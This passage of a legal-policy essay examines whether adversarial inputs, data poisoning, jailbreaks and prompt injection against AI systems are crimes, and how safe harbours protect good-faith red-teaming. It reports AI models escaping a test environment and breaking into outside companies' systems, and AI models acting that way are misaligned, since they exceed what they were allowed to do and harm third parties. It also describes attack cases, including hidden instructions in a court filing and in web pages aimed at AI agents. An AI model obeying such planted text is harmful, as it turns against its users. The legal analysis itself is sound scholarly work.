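| Poisoning through user feedback | No | Yes |
| Tampering with a model that others download | Yes | Possibly |
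| Exploiting an ordinary software flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Direct prompt injection | Unclear | Probably, if it impairs the system for other users |
| Indirect prompt injection | Unclear | Unclear, even if it impairs the system |

The answers for adversarial inputs and reprogramming are hard to reconcile. In reprogramming, the attacker sends inputs designed to make a model do a different task, such as making an image classifier count squares. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that this impairs the system's integrity. But the attacker changes only the input, as in evasion, and the model works normally for everyone else. Albert and colleagues are more cautious, and think that repurposing a language model could count as damage if it also affects other users. Their test is better because it depends on what the attack does to the system.

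Calo and colleagues chose harder cases, in which the attacker never sends the operator a query. In one, the founder of a driverless car company takes the company's fleet off the road and defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign, and someone is injured. A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted false information to the car and endangered the public. The defence could reply that a sign is part of the street, that the car's sensor is meant to look at signs, and that the collision damaged the car and injured a person but did not damage the software.

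The same arguments apply to a shoplifter who wears make-up that causes a shop's face recognition system to misidentify them as somebody else. Under the CFAA, it is difficult to treat altering the sign as hacking and wearing the make-up as lawful. The sign caused an injury, and the founder had no right to alter it, whereas people may paint their own faces. Those differences matter most to other people, but neither helps to decide whether someone transmitted information to a computer and damaged it.

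In *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (UW Tech Policy Lab, 2024), a published panel discussion, Ryan Calo warned against simply widening the definition of hacking, because a traveller who wore make-up to confuse a government camera at an airport could then be guilty of a misdemeanour. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took the narrowest view, that tricking a computer never exceeds a person's authority. Calo asked whether she would want to defend someone who had caused a pile-up by altering a stop sign, and she answered that there are other ways to make that illegal. She has a good point, since assault and homicide laws already apply to someone who causes a crash, and they depend on the injury and the person's fault, regardless of what happened inside the car's computer.

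Ordinary criminal law is less helpful when the harm is a disclosure. In another hypothetical case, an abusive man buys a local television advertisement containing a sound that means nothing to people. His former partner's voice assistant hears it and posts her location online. The sound seems to count as a "command", but the assistant accepts spoken commands from anyone in the room, and it still works perfectly afterwards. If a court requires damage to the device, broadcasting the sound may not break the damage rule, however dangerous the disclosure is to the woman.

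Poisoning fits the damage rule better because it changes the model. Calo and colleagues imagine a lender that invites the public to rate behaviour as risky or cautious. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures rated as cautious, and one of them, whose social media page is full of such pictures, gets a loan and defaults. Calo and colleagues compare the teenagers to the defendant in *United States v. Kane*, who found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court declined to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security. Not having bypassed security is a good defence to a charge of unauthorised access but a weaker one to a charge of intentional damage, because a lender that invites ratings has not agreed to let people corrupt its model.

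An artist who posts pictures altered with Nightshade has a similar legal problem, because the tool is meant to make a model fail. The artist could argue that the company's own crawler fetched the pictures and that the artist sent nothing to the model. If a court rejected that argument, the artist's wish to protect their work would not be a defence.

Neither rule does much to protect people whose data a model has memorised. Calo and colleagues describe an employee in the United States who has permission to use a drug-dosing model and reconstructs the patient records that a European company used to train it. The employee bypassed no access restriction and did not damage the model, so the patients would have to rely on privacy law.

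Operators can often sue for breach of contract instead. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that collecting public web pages was not unauthorised access. But a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ later agreed to a judgment that included $500,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A developer whose terms forbid distillation could make a similar claim.

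### Is jailbreaking unauthorised access?

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that tricking a model can be a crime. On this view, a user who knowingly bypasses the code that restricts a model's output gains access without authorisation. The model's answer counts as information whether it was stored or newly generated. The wording of the prompt can help to prove intent. In one experiment, a chatbot refused to write a post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate it. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) defends the same conclusion at greater length, arguing that the attacker reaches parts of the system that the developers did not authorise them to access.

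The argument depends on what counts as a separate "area" of a language model, and Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in *Van Buren*. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a forbidden area. A user who types into the ordinary prompt box has not done so, even if the answer reveals a secret. Albert and colleagues compare this user to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks somebody inside into revealing confidential information. Other passages suggest that obtaining information located in a forbidden area is enough, however the person gets it. On that reading, extracting private training data could be an offence.

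The second reading is plausible for the system prompt, which exists as text before the user asks for it, and perhaps for memorised records. It is less convincing for a typical jailbreak. If a model writes a phishing email at a user's request, the email was not "located" anywhere beforehand, and the model produced it with the same parameters it uses for permitted answers.

It is also unclear whether a model's refusals are gates. Kilovaty calls the restrictions hard-coded. This may be true of a separate filter that blocks certain words, but many refusals are tendencies the model acquired in training. A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it on the next attempt, so whether the user has committed an offence might depend on chance. The legal scholar Orin Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and only bypassing a real barrier is a crime. Kilovaty concedes that this distinction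 is hard to apply to generative AI.

### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Kilovaty's most intuitive argument is an analogy between tricking a model and SQL injection, an attack on databases. In both attacks, somebody supplies a command where the system's designer expected ordinary content. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. If a website inserts a visitor's input into an SQL command without checking it, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database then runs the fragment and may return or delete every customer's record. Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorised and illegal.

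Tricking a language model differs from SQL injection in other respects. A database's owner decides who may see each record, so there is usually no doubt that an attacker who retrieves another customer's address has obtained something off limits. A programmer can also prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the user's text in one stream. Typing SQL into a box for names is plainly misuse, but every prompt is an instruction of some kind, and a user who asks a chatbot to play a character may be doing exactly what its operator advertises.

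The analogy to SQL injection is strongest when a model has access to a database. Suppose a shop's chatbot can look up stored orders, and a customer's prompt makes it reveal somebody else's. The shop did not let customers open each other's orders, so a court could treat this much like SQL injection without deciding whether every jailbreak is a crime. It could also consider that the attacker took a third party's information, a distinction that Kilovaty's broader argument leaves out.

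Albert and colleagues suggest that treating the language model itself as a powerful database would widen liability, but doing so could just as easily narrow it. If the model is a single database that the user has permission to query, no part of it is off limits to the user.

Kilovaty would have prosecutors concentrate on serious cases, such as malicious code or images of child abuse, rather than pursue every jailbreak. But the CFAA grades stolen information by its monetary value, not its danger. Kilovaty therefore suggests that the law may need a new approach based on the user's mental state and the content they obtain. Such a law would distinguish a novelist from a fraudster better than the gate test does. It would also regulate content more than hacking, so a person who jailbroke a model would be no guiltier than one who got the same malicious code from a model without restrictions.

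Companies have reasons to prefer a broad definition of unauthorised access. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The newspaper was collecting evidence that the model could reproduce its articles. If the definition covered prompts that break an operator's rules, an operator could use the CFAA against people trying to prove that it wronged them.

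### The author of hidden text

A person who hides instructions in a web page may never access the AI agent that reads them. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that this leaves a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), because the attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their access. The attacker writes on their own page, so they bypass no access restrictions. The agent has permission to read the page and to use its owner's accounts, so it doesn't bypass any either. The owner doesn't know that anything is wrong.

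Albert and colleagues agree that the access rule is difficult to apply, because an innocent user is the one who accesses the system. They suggest that a court could treat that user as the attacker's tool, but call the theory novel. General criminal law supports it more than they allow. Under section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, someone who wilfully causes another person to do an act is punishable as a principal if the act would have been a crime had they done it directly. An attacker who logged in to a stranger's email and forwarded the messages would clearly break the access rule. A prosecutor could argue that an attacker commits the same crime by hiding an instruction that makes the stranger's assistant forward them. The argument might not help a victim who sued, because the provision concerns criminal punishment.

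The damage rule covers anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission" of a command, and the word "causes" suggests that an attacker need not send the command personally. People who spread viruses by email also rely on somebody else to open the attachment. But an attacker who hides a prompt relies on a model's response, which is less predictable than a program's. Albert and colleagues consider it uncertain whether courts would find that the attacker transmitted the command and intended the damage.

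There is also some doubt about whether ordinary English can be a "command". In *MBTA v. Anderson*, a transit authority tried in 2008 to stop students from giving a talk on how to ride the Boston subway for free, arguing that the talk would transmit damaging information. The judge suggested at a hearing that "information" in the statute should have a technical meaning, like the neighboring words "program", "code" and "command", but the parties settled before a full ruling. The case is of only limited help to the author of a hidden prompt, because a talk to an audience differs from a sentence that a machine will act on. A broad reading of the statute would still raise free speech questions, since the same sentence can be an example in an article and an attack on an agent that reads it.

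The gap is therefore widest when hidden text makes an agent disclose information without damaging anything. If the text makes the agent delete its owner's backups, the damage rule fits much better. Khanna would close the gap by redefining "exceeds authorized access" to include making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. That wording would cover email theft, but it could also cover the prompts that the ICML conference organisers hid in papers to catch reviewers using chatbots. An amendment that also required harming the user or taking their information would separate these cases better.

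Khanna also proposes that operators of agents should have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. This duty would give bystanders someone to sue even when nobody can find out who wrote the injected text. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took a similar approach to SQL injection in its 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess.

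### Who accesses a website through an agent?

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a case about a shopping agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity had declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them.

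Amazon sued and in March won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided. According to Harvard's JOLT Digest, the lower court held that a user's permission did not authorise Perplexity's access once Amazon had withdrawn its own permission. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because it held that the users, with the Assistant's help, had probably accessed Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not.

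The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read this to mean a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an agent.

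The ruling is narrow because it concerns the likely outcome of the case, not a final judgment, and depends on how Perplexity built the product. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the result might differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Two agents that do the same shopping for the same customer could therefore be treated differently under the law because their data take different routes. The route is a reasonable basis for deciding who accessed a computer, but it has little to do with whether anyone was harmed.

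The ruling might also allow Amazon to bring claims against users, if they are the ones who access Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy's article, and points out that the court left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. He adds that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, although that company may have been more involved in what its customers did.

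The court's reasoning could support either side in a case of indirect prompt injection, which it did not have to consider. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction on a product page that makes an assistant buy something its user does not want. The order comes from the user's browser, which suggests that the user accessed the shop, rather than the attacker. But the court treated the Assistant as a tool that carries out its user's directions, and if the attacker has taken over those directions, the attacker is arguably now the one using the tool.

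An AI agent may break into a system that nobody told it to enter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, carrying out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to gain such access would commit a crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company might be liable for recklessly causing damage if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. They cite *United States v. Morris*, in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government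 and military computers. But section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the companies apparently intended their models to attack only test systems. If an agent is merely a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, its own goals cannot satisfy the intent requirement. An executive order of June 2026 makes CFAA cases involving AI agents a priority for prosecutors, but it does not change the mental state that the statute requires.

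### A hidden prompt in a court filing

Courts can also punish a trick that fails. Matthew Elliott, representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, hid instructions in a motion in tiny white type. In them, he told any AI model reading the document to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's decision against him. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper (Bush and Gray, 2026, *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*).

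The judge warned Elliott not to hide text, but Elliott kept doing it, this time with nonsense and a link to the cartoon character SpongeBob. Elliott said he had suspected the court of using AI to make decisions and wanted to "audit" it. The judge did not believe him. Like the hidden requests for praise in academic papers, the supposed test would have benefited the person running it.

On 6 August 2026, the judge took away Elliott's right to file documents electronically. Elliott can still file on paper, where hidden prompts are much harder to use. This appears to be the first time an American court has punished a litigant for prompt injection.

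According to Alston & Bird, the judge compared Elliott's hidden text to a private message to the court, which the other side could not see or answer. He also found it incompatible with the good faith that Connecticut's court rules require of anyone who files a document. He did not need to find that Elliott had accessed or damaged a computer. These rules apply to the attempt itself. Paganini (2026), in *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*, notes that the court had no AI agent to trick, so Elliott's opponent suffered no unfair ruling. A prosecutor relying on the CFAA would have struggled to identify any computer that Elliott was trying to enter or damage.

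Judge Spader also mentioned a similar case in Brazil, where the court's AI tool had detected the hidden prompt, so there was at least a real system for it to influence. The Brazilian court likewise held that the prompt offended the integrity of the proceedings. Neither court accepted the failure to deceive as an excuse. This is easier to justify under a duty of honesty towards the court than under a general law against hacking, because a litigant has promised to deal openly with the judge and the other side. Someone who publishes a strange sentence on their own website, where AI agents read it, has usually made no such promise.

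### Britain and the European Union

The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, has a definition of illegal access similar to the American one. As Calo and colleagues note, the treaty defines it as access to all or part of a computer system "without right". National laws add different things to this definition.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised, with a maximum sentence of two years. A separate offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about whether the act will do so. Under the Act, causing an act counts as doing it, and temporary impairment counts as impairment. Both rules would help a prosecutor in a case against someone who hid a prompt for another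 person's agent to read.

English courts have also considered purpose when deciding what an owner has authorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court accepted that anyone with an email address normally consents to receiving emails, but held that this consent does not extend to emails sent to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a chatbot's operator consents to questions but not to messages meant to stop the chatbot from working. *Van Buren* makes this argument harder under the American access rule, although American courts reach similar results for floods of email through the damage rule.

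The most serious British offence, added in 2015, applies when an unauthorised act causes serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or creates a significant risk of it, and the person intended such damage or was reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or risks loss of life, illness, injury or serious damage to national security. Someone who poisoned a hospital's diagnostic model could therefore commit this offence before any patient was hurt. The American rule also allows a life sentence, but a completed offence under it requires damage to a computer, whereas in Britain a significant risk to people can be enough.

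A 2013 European Union directive sets minimum standards for national laws. Member states must criminalise intentional access without right when the person gets past a security measure, except in minor cases. This is close to the narrow reading of the CFAA, and a jailbreak would raise the same doubt about whether a model's refusal is a security measure. Member states must also punish intentional interference with systems and data. The maximum sentence for interference must be at least two years, and at least five if it causes serious damage or affects critical infrastructure. Each country decides what "serious damage" means, but the directive gives the loss of personal data as one example.

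These heavier penalties apply to interference, not to access alone, so in Europe too, a person who quietly recovers patients' records from a model may face a lighter sentence than one who stops the model from working. Altered road signs are also hard to classify. A British court would have to decide whether putting a sticker on a stop sign was an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" before it could consider how many people the sticker had endangered.

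## How do rules separate good-faith testing from malicious attack?

Researchers and criminals use the same techniques, so a rule that protects only researchers has to depend on something else, such as the person's intent, the care they take or permission from someone in authority. Most existing rules combine these.

### The Justice Department's definition

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it to be. The instruction is in *9-48.000*, the section of the prosecutors' manual on the CFAA.

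The definition of good-faith security research has three conditions. The person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. They must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". They must use what they learn "primarily" to make that kind of device or service, or the people who use it, safer.

Good-faith testing therefore requires both good intentions and care to avoid harm. A researcher who puts stickers on a stop sign at a public crossroads may only want safer cars, but has not designed the test to avoid harm. Someone else might probe a hospital's model without disturbing any patient's treatment, then demand money to keep the flaw secret. This is extortion, which the manual gives as its example of bad faith.

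The word "designed" puts the focus on how the person planned the test. A tester who took sensible precautions could still qualify if something unexpected broke, while a reckless one might not qualify even if nobody got hurt. Elsewhere, the policy requires prosecutors to consider the risk of bodily harm and the crime's effect on third parties. The policy therefore gives weight to motive and harm, although the CFAA's basic access offence depends on neither.

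The definition fits some tests of AI better than others. An input that fools a bank's fraud detector exploits what most people would call a security flaw. But a chatbot that gives racist answers may be secure, so a researcher who studies those answers may not be doing "security research". Another part of the policy gives that researcher some protection by ruling out charges based solely on breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public.

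An operator can weaken this protection by sending a clear cease-and-desist letter. Once the researcher has received and understood it, the department considers any further access unauthorised. The operator does not have to show that the research was harming anyone.

### What the policy does not prevent

Federal prosecutors must follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, and the manual states that it creates no right a defendant can enforce. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), welcomed the clarity the policy gave to "ethical" hackers. But Krebs on Security (2022), a cybersecurity news site, reported that legal experts still advised caution because researchers could not use the policy as a defence in court. The policy also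 has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as an analysis on Mondaq points out, so a company can sue a researcher whom the government would not prosecute.

The policy is probably still in force. In July 2025, the manual's section on disputes between prosecuting offices still required compliance with it (Department of Justice). The department has archived its 2022 press release announcing the policy, but doing so does not repeal the policy.

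### When an operator calls testing "hacking"

Operators have the strongest reason to object to a test when its results could be used against them. As Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, OpenAI tried to have The New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to make it reproduce articles.

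"Hacking" is a defensible description of the Times's technique, since people who want to steal private training data also use deceptive prompts. But the word does not describe the newspaper's motive or the harm, if any, to others. The Times was looking for evidence, and the text it recovered was its own. OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report flaws in its products, so the word alone does not show that the newspaper did anything wrong.

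If only contrived prompts produce copied articles, OpenAI could fairly argue that ordinary users rarely see them. That argument would be relevant to how much damage the copying did, but it would not make the newspaper an intruder.

The Times would have trouble meeting the Justice Department's definition, however, because it was not looking for a security flaw and used the results mainly to support a lawsuit. An artist or a borrower who tests a model to find out whether its operator has wronged them would have the same difficulty. Such tests may be harmless and useful to the public, but they are not security research in the usual sense.

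Operators can also discourage such tests through contracts. Longpre and colleagues report that Midjourney, which runs an image generator, changed its terms to threaten users with suspension or legal action after research into copyright. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a downloadable language model, ended the right to use the model for people who relied on its outputs in intellectual property litigation.

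### Do these threats deter research?

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but the cases they describe include that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper who had investigated "visual plagiarism" by Midjourney. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult when a company also blocks the researcher's credit card and email address.

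Longpre et al. also drew on informal discussions, among themselves and with colleagues, to describe researchers who start work only after seeing what happens to others, or who share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Fear of reprisals also gives researchers a reason to study milder problems, such as offensive text instead of more disturbing images.

This is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, which leaves out anyone the threats deterred completely. The participants also stood to benefit from the protections the paper proposes. The suspensions are stronger evidence, but each shows only that a company interrupted someone's work, not that anyone else gave up theirs.

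Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 social media researchers said they had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk would sue.

Deterrence can also skew which models people test. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this research concerned OpenAI's models or Llama 2, partly because researchers could run Llama 2 on their own computers without the risk of a company closing their accounts. If researchers test other models less, flaws in those models are more likely to go unnoticed until they harm users.

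### A safe harbour for AI evaluation

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises to researchers, one not to sue them and one not to suspend their accounts. Both would cover research into any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids, including biased or abusive output as well as security flaws.

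Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would state that the work was done in good faith.

The technical safe harbour addresses account suspensions, which a company can impose without going to court. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, let them appeal suspensions and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research because the findings might be against its interests. That promise would help someone in Southen's position. It might also help a newspaper gathering evidence for a lawsuit, if that work counted as good-faith research.

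Who judges good faith matters as much as how it is defined. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. A company with that power can withdraw protection from a researcher who has embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct to a court or an independent reviewer.

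A company's promise under this proposal cannot give testers immunity from criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content.

### What companies and lawmakers did next

After reading a draft of the proposal, and before it was public, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope of these terms unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

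Researchers also sought protection under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that a model's safeguards are such measures. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had an exemption, and the Justice Department took its definition of good faith from the Office's 2021 review.

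In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The exemption would have covered research into biased, sexually explicit and infringing output. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, had supported allowing this research. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms and not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act.

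Her reasoning is sound on account bans, because an exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from closing an account. It also offers researchers some reassurance that section 1201 is not their main obstacle. But the refusal did not establish that bypassing a model's safeguards is lawful. An official also told reporters that it was not a verdict on the value of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The next three-yearly decision is due in 2027.

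Companies have continued to write their own rules. IBM (2025) adopted a safe harbour policy that borrows much of the Justice Department's wording but adds "and IBM" to the requirement that testers avoid harm to individuals and the public. If harm to IBM includes bad publicity, the policy could exclude a researcher who protects the public by exposing a flaw that IBM would rather keep quiet.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, has tried to standardise these promises. In January 2026 it released a framework that organisations can use to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy and extends to AI safety and unintended outputs, which the federal definition may not cover. The framework can bind only the organisations that adopt it, so researchers still have to check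 each company's terms.

When a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne's older safe harbour refers them to common best practice in security research. This is fairer than letting the company alone decide, but best practice for testing AI is less settled. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed even about whether to warn a company before publishing a jailbreak.

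### Can criminals claim good faith?

A criminal can easily claim to be a researcher. When the Justice Department announced its policy, it warned that such a claim is "not a free pass" (Department of Justice). The proposed safe harbours address this problem by protecting only researchers who meet certain duties. The table lists the main duties in Longpre and colleagues' proposal and the kind of false claim each would help expose.

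| Subject | What the researcher must do | Whose claim it would undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test only the systems that the company has opened to testing | An intruder who uses one flaw to reach other systems |
| Disclosure | Report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days | Someone who sells or exploits a flaw |
| Harm | Avoid disrupting systems, destroying data or making the service worse for users | A saboteur |
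| Other people's data | Never seek it out; on finding any, stop, report it and delete all copies | A data thief |

These duties define good faith by what someone did rather than what they were thinking. Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not make malicious use easier, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection.

That argument works well for lawsuits, where a court can examine months of records, but less well for account suspensions, where a company may have only minutes to decide whether to cut off someone asking its model for malicious code. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from criminals is the main difficulty, and suggest two ways to handle this. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to them. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first and give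 researchers a fair appeal. Advance approval prevents interruptions but favours people with the right connections. Anyone could use the appeal process, though a decision may come too late to save an experiment.

The duties also protect bystanders only to a limited extent. Reporting a jailbreak to one company does not protect the users of another company's model, where the same prompt may work. Some results are also dangerous in themselves. A researcher who finds a stranger's medical record can delete it, but someone who has extracted instructions for a weapon may remember them. A malicious chemist could obtain the instructions, report the jailbreak the same day and appear to have followed every rule.

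### Permission to test for child abuse images

British law requires prior permission for tests of whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, because such tests can themselves be harmful. Testing this directly means trying to generate the material, and creating or possessing it is a crime whatever the tester's purpose. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods instead.

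Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for testers it has authorised to check whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or could be used to do so. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It can extend to a new offence of possessing an AI model optimised to produce child abuse images, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026).

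The tester's purpose still matters under this scheme, but it is no longer enough. A researcher without authorisation would not have the defence, even with the same aim and stricter precautions. The benefit is that police can check whether a tester has permission without judging their sincerity, and nobody caught with illegal images can use an invented research project as a defence.

Permission can also come with conditions. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers could vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to cover the cost of the scheme, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office planned to consult experts on safeguards to keep the images from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who see them.

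These precautions are reasonable because the test can harm people who have no part in it. AISI notes that generated images can depict real children, so a leak could hurt a child with no connection to the model or the tester. A text jailbreak that produces an insult carries no comparable risk, and requiring a government licence for it would stop much useful research for little benefit.

The main disadvantage is that the government chooses the testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, such as AI developers and charities. A developer that tests its own model has a reason to hope for a good result, so the scheme will depend heavily on the charities and any independent researchers ministers authorise.

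The power to create the defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers must create it through regulations that Parliament approves, and they do not appear to have made any yet. Until they do, a charity that tests an image model in this way risks committing a crime, however careful it is.

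## What follows when a rule turns on technique, intent or harm?

Under the British scheme for testing image models, a tester's liability depends on whether they had permission. Most other rules depend on what a person did, what they intended or what resulted. A rule about technique is usually the easiest to apply, because an investigator can examine the altered object without asking why anyone altered it, but it can also punish people who harmed nobody.

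### Florida's law on number plates

Police and private companies use automated plate readers, cameras whose software finds and reads each number plate in view and records where and when the car passed. The musician and engineer Benn Jordan has demonstrated a decal of small dots that leaves every character on the plate readable to people, but the software often fails to recognise the plate and records nothing (Carscoops, *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, 2025). The decal is an adversarial input, like the stickers on a stop sign.

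The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) took effect on 1 October 2025 and has two relevant sections. Section 320.061 forbids attaching any material to or around a plate if the material interferes with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability" of any detail or with the ability to record it. Jordan's decal seems to fall under this ban. A driver could argue that the camera recorded the plate, since its pictures show the number clearly, and that only the software failed. That argument is weaker against the ban on interfering with "detectability".

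Section 320.262 bans a "license plate obscuring device", which is a manual, electronic or mechanical device designed or adapted to hide a plate or interfere with its recording. Buying or owning one is a second-degree misdemeanour, with up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine. Making or selling one is a more serious misdemeanour, and using one to help commit a crime or escape detection for it is a felony. A court might decide that a printed sticker is not a "device", because the section's examples are mechanisms that flip or switch plates.

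Section 320.061 punishes only people who violate it "knowingly", so someone who buys a used car without noticing the decal should have a defence. Section 320.262 covers a device only if somebody designed or adapted it for a listed purpose. Liability therefore depends partly on mental state and purpose, although Carscoops concluded that the law appears to put the protection of plate readers ahead of intent. Motive makes no difference to the basic offences, so someone who attaches the decal to keep visits to a clinic private has no defence.

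Early enforcement had little to do with AI. Miami-Dade County alone issued more than 400 tickets under the law, and in December 2025 police arrested a driver because a decorative frame partly covered the "S" in "Sunshine State", according to SlashGear's *Lawsuit Could See Florida License Plate Law Declared Unconstitutional*. Jalopnik's *Lawsuit Seeks To Strike Down Florida License Plate Frame Ban* recounts that the driver went to jail even though the letter was still readable and the car was a rental. The word "knowingly" should protect someone who rents a car with a frame already on it, but in practice it may help only in court, after the arrest.

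Officials disagreed about what the law covered. The City of Weston told residents that the law was aimed at intentional obscuring and that most drivers were unlikely to face jail for a first offence involving a frame. The Florida Police Chiefs Association's *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025) notes that a frame is very different from the sprays and coatings the statute lists. News4JAX's *Florida law challenged in federal court after drivers face criminal charges* (2026) reports that by March 2026, drivers had challenged the law in federal court and enforcement still varied across the state.

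Legislators then narrowed the ban. Under the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to transportation* (2026), section 320.061 covers only material that interferes with the plate number or the validation sticker, and drivers may use frames that leave both visible. The change took effect on 1 October 2026, according to ClickOrlando's *New Florida license plate law takes effect this year* (2026). It should protect the driver with the covered "S", but not the driver with the decal, because interfering with the ability to record the number is still an offence. There appears to be no publicly known prosecution over a pattern designed to confuse a plate reader.

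The ban also applies where there is no plate reader to interfere with. FOX 35 Orlando's *License plate readers and traffic cameras* (2026) reports that Florida agencies were removing the readers from state roads by September 2026.

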